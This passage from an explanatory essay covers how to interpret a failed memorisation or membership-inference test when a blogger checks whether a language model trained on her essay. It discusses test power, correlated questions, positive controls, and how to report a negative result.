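The last row might suit a blog that has been open to crawlers for ten years. Even with a test that catches 95% of used texts, the probability that the text was used would still be 31% after a failed test.

The false positive rate matters much less for a failed test than for a positive result. If the true rate were 5% instead of 1%, the middle figure in the table would rise only from 29% to 30%. But a positive result from a test with 5% power raises the probability from 50% to 83% if the false positive rate is 1%, and leaves it at 50% if the rate is 5%. A true rate several times the intended one is realistic. In one of Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments on image classifiers, a threshold meant to give a false positive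 rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average.

### Why more questions help less than they seem to

Suppose each question about the clock essay has 30% power and a 1% false positive rate. One wrong answer lowers the probability that the essay was used for training from 50% to 41%. If wrong answers were independent, a second would lower it to 33%, and ten in total would lower it to 3%.

Suppose the blogger asks "How much time did the clock lose each week?" and "By how many minutes was the clock slow after seven days?" The model either gets both right or gets both wrong. If the developer used the essay, the chance that both fail is 70%, the same as for one question. The second wrong answer therefore leaves the probability that the essay was used at 41%.

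Most sets of questions fall somewhere between these extremes, because the failures share causes. The training data may have included only one copy of the essay, and later training may have erased its effect. The model may have stored the text without connecting it to the title, or a rule against reproducing articles may block every answer. Recall also fails more often on rare facts, as Calderon and colleagues found, and almost any question about a little-read blog post requires recalling one.

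A failed test can lower the probability that the developer used an essay only so far, because the model may have trained on the essay without storing it. Suppose the probability starts at 50%. If the developer used the essay, there is a 40% chance that the model stored it well enough to answer each question correctly 75% of the time. A model that didn't store the essay, whether or not it trained on it, guesses correctly 1% of the time. One wrong answer then lowers the probability to 41%. Ten wrong answers lower it to 37.5%, and a thousand would not lower it any further.

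Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from Leslie Kish. It can be written as

effective number of questions = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1))

where n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between the answers to any two of them. At a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth about 1.8 independent ones. At 1, they are worth one, a point that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also makes about groups of related test questions. The formula describes the precision of an average score, so it is only a rough guide to power.

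Repeating a question has the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent understates the error. The blogger can ask a question fifty times to estimate how often the model answers it correctly, but she can't count those answers as fifty separate tests of whether the developer used her essay.

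The blogger can remove some shared causes of failure by changing the format, for example by supplying the lead-in or offering a choice of names. Testing more essays can help more, if the developer probably used either all of them or none. For 80% power at a 5% false positive rate, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs of documents with their ideal comparison model and 87 with an earlier version of the same model. Failing a test with that power and false positive rate would lower a 50% chance that the text was used to 17%. She has neither comparison model when she tests a commercial model.

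### Estimating the power

A tester can estimate power by counting how many positive controls the test detects. The controls need to resemble the disputed text in kind, length and number of copies.

Some kinds of text are easier to detect than others, even when the number of copies is the same. Banaei and colleagues tested texts that had gone into the training data once, with a separate threshold for each kind. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full scientific papers. On papers of at least 4,096 tokens, testing more of the text raised the AUC from 0.587 for the first 16 tokens to 0.726 for the first 4,096, but including the rest of the paper added almost nothing. The clock essay is 2,700 tokens long, so short comments and books would both be poor controls for it.

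Famous texts are the wrong comparison because models recall them much more easily. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost as completely as *Harry Potter*, but Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books they tested. A tester who tried only those two novels would estimate that the test detects nearly every text used in training, and would then wrongly treat a failure on an obscure novel as strong evidence that Meta had not used it.

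For an open model with public data, the blogger could search for posts that resemble hers and have about as many copies. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also describes a way to get matching unused texts. It takes a Pythia model from partway through training and compares texts the model has already processed with texts due later in the same run. Programs that looked only at the texts could not tell the two groups apart. On the smallest model, one test caught about two and a half times as many used texts as chance would at a 1% false positive rate, but it did worse on larger models.

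The test's power measured on Pythia does not apply to GPT-6 Astra. To estimate its power on a commercial model, the blogger would need posts from an archive that the developer has admitted using, and few writers have a list of such posts. She would also need to choose the posts before testing them, because picking ones that the model seems to recognise would make her estimate too high.

The table gives the number of controls needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the test's power exceeds a given level.

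| Power to be exceeded | If the test misses none | If it misses one | If it misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The first column is based on the chance of detecting all n controls. If the true power were 95%, that chance would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The tester should fix the number of controls in advance instead of adding more until the result looks good. The controls must also be independent, so 59 posts from one blog would not be enough if they all depend on the same crawl.

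*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual margin-of-error formula for samples smaller than a few hundred. If a test detects 20 controls out of 20, that formula gives a power of 100% with a margin of error of zero. The exact calculation shows only that power is probably above 86%.

The blogger often won't know how many copies of her essay the training data would contain, so she should average the test's power over the possibilities. If she thinks a power of 5% and a power of 95% are equally likely, the average is 50%, and a failed test lowers a 50% chance that the essay was used to 34%.

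### When a failed test is informative

Suppose 300 sites reposted a poem in 2023, well before a model's effective cutoff for such sites. The model can continue all 59 of a set of equally widespread poems that its developer is known to have used, but not this one. This is the third case in the first table, which requires heavy copying before the cutoff, a sensitive test and positive controls that succeed. A failure in this case is strong evidence that the poem wasn't used.

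The training data may contain fewer copies of the poem than the web does, because deduplication might have reduced the 300 to one. If the chance of that is 20%, and power is 5% with one copy and 95% with hundreds, the average power is 77%. The failed test then lowers a 50% chance that the poem was used to 19%, rather than to the 5% it would reach if power were 95%. The failed test is stronger evidence against training on hundreds of copies than against training on the poem at all. Power measured on positive controls chosen by their number of copies on the web would already account for deduplication, provided the developer filtered them in the same way.

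### Reporting a negative result

A report should limit its conclusion to the test that was run. The European Data Protection Board (2024), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, applies this rule to developers who argue that nobody can extract personal data from their models. It wrote in its opinion on AI models that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Similarly, a developer could not use the blogger's failed test to prove that it had left her essay out of its training data.

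It also helps to decide beforehand what a negative result would mean. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this when detecting changes in a model's behaviour. The method compares two samples from the same model, where there is no difference to find, checks that it detects known differences, and uses preset limits for how small a difference must be to count as none. The equivalent for a recall test is to fix the pass mark and the controls in advance, and to state the lowest power at which a failure would count as evidence.

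With invented results, the blogger's report could read:

Without search, memory or a system prompt, the model correctly answered two of ten questions about "The Clock on the Landing", below the pass mark of six set in advance. The same test detected 4 of 20 comparable posts that the developer is known to have used, and none of 20 unpublished ones. The test therefore detects about 20% of used posts like these, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%. If the probability that the developer used the essay was 50% before the test, this result lowers it to about 44%. The result applies only to this version of the model and these questions.

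If the test had detected none of the 20 used posts, she should report the result as inconclusive. The test's power could still be as high as about 14%, but she would have no evidence that it can detect training on a post like hers.
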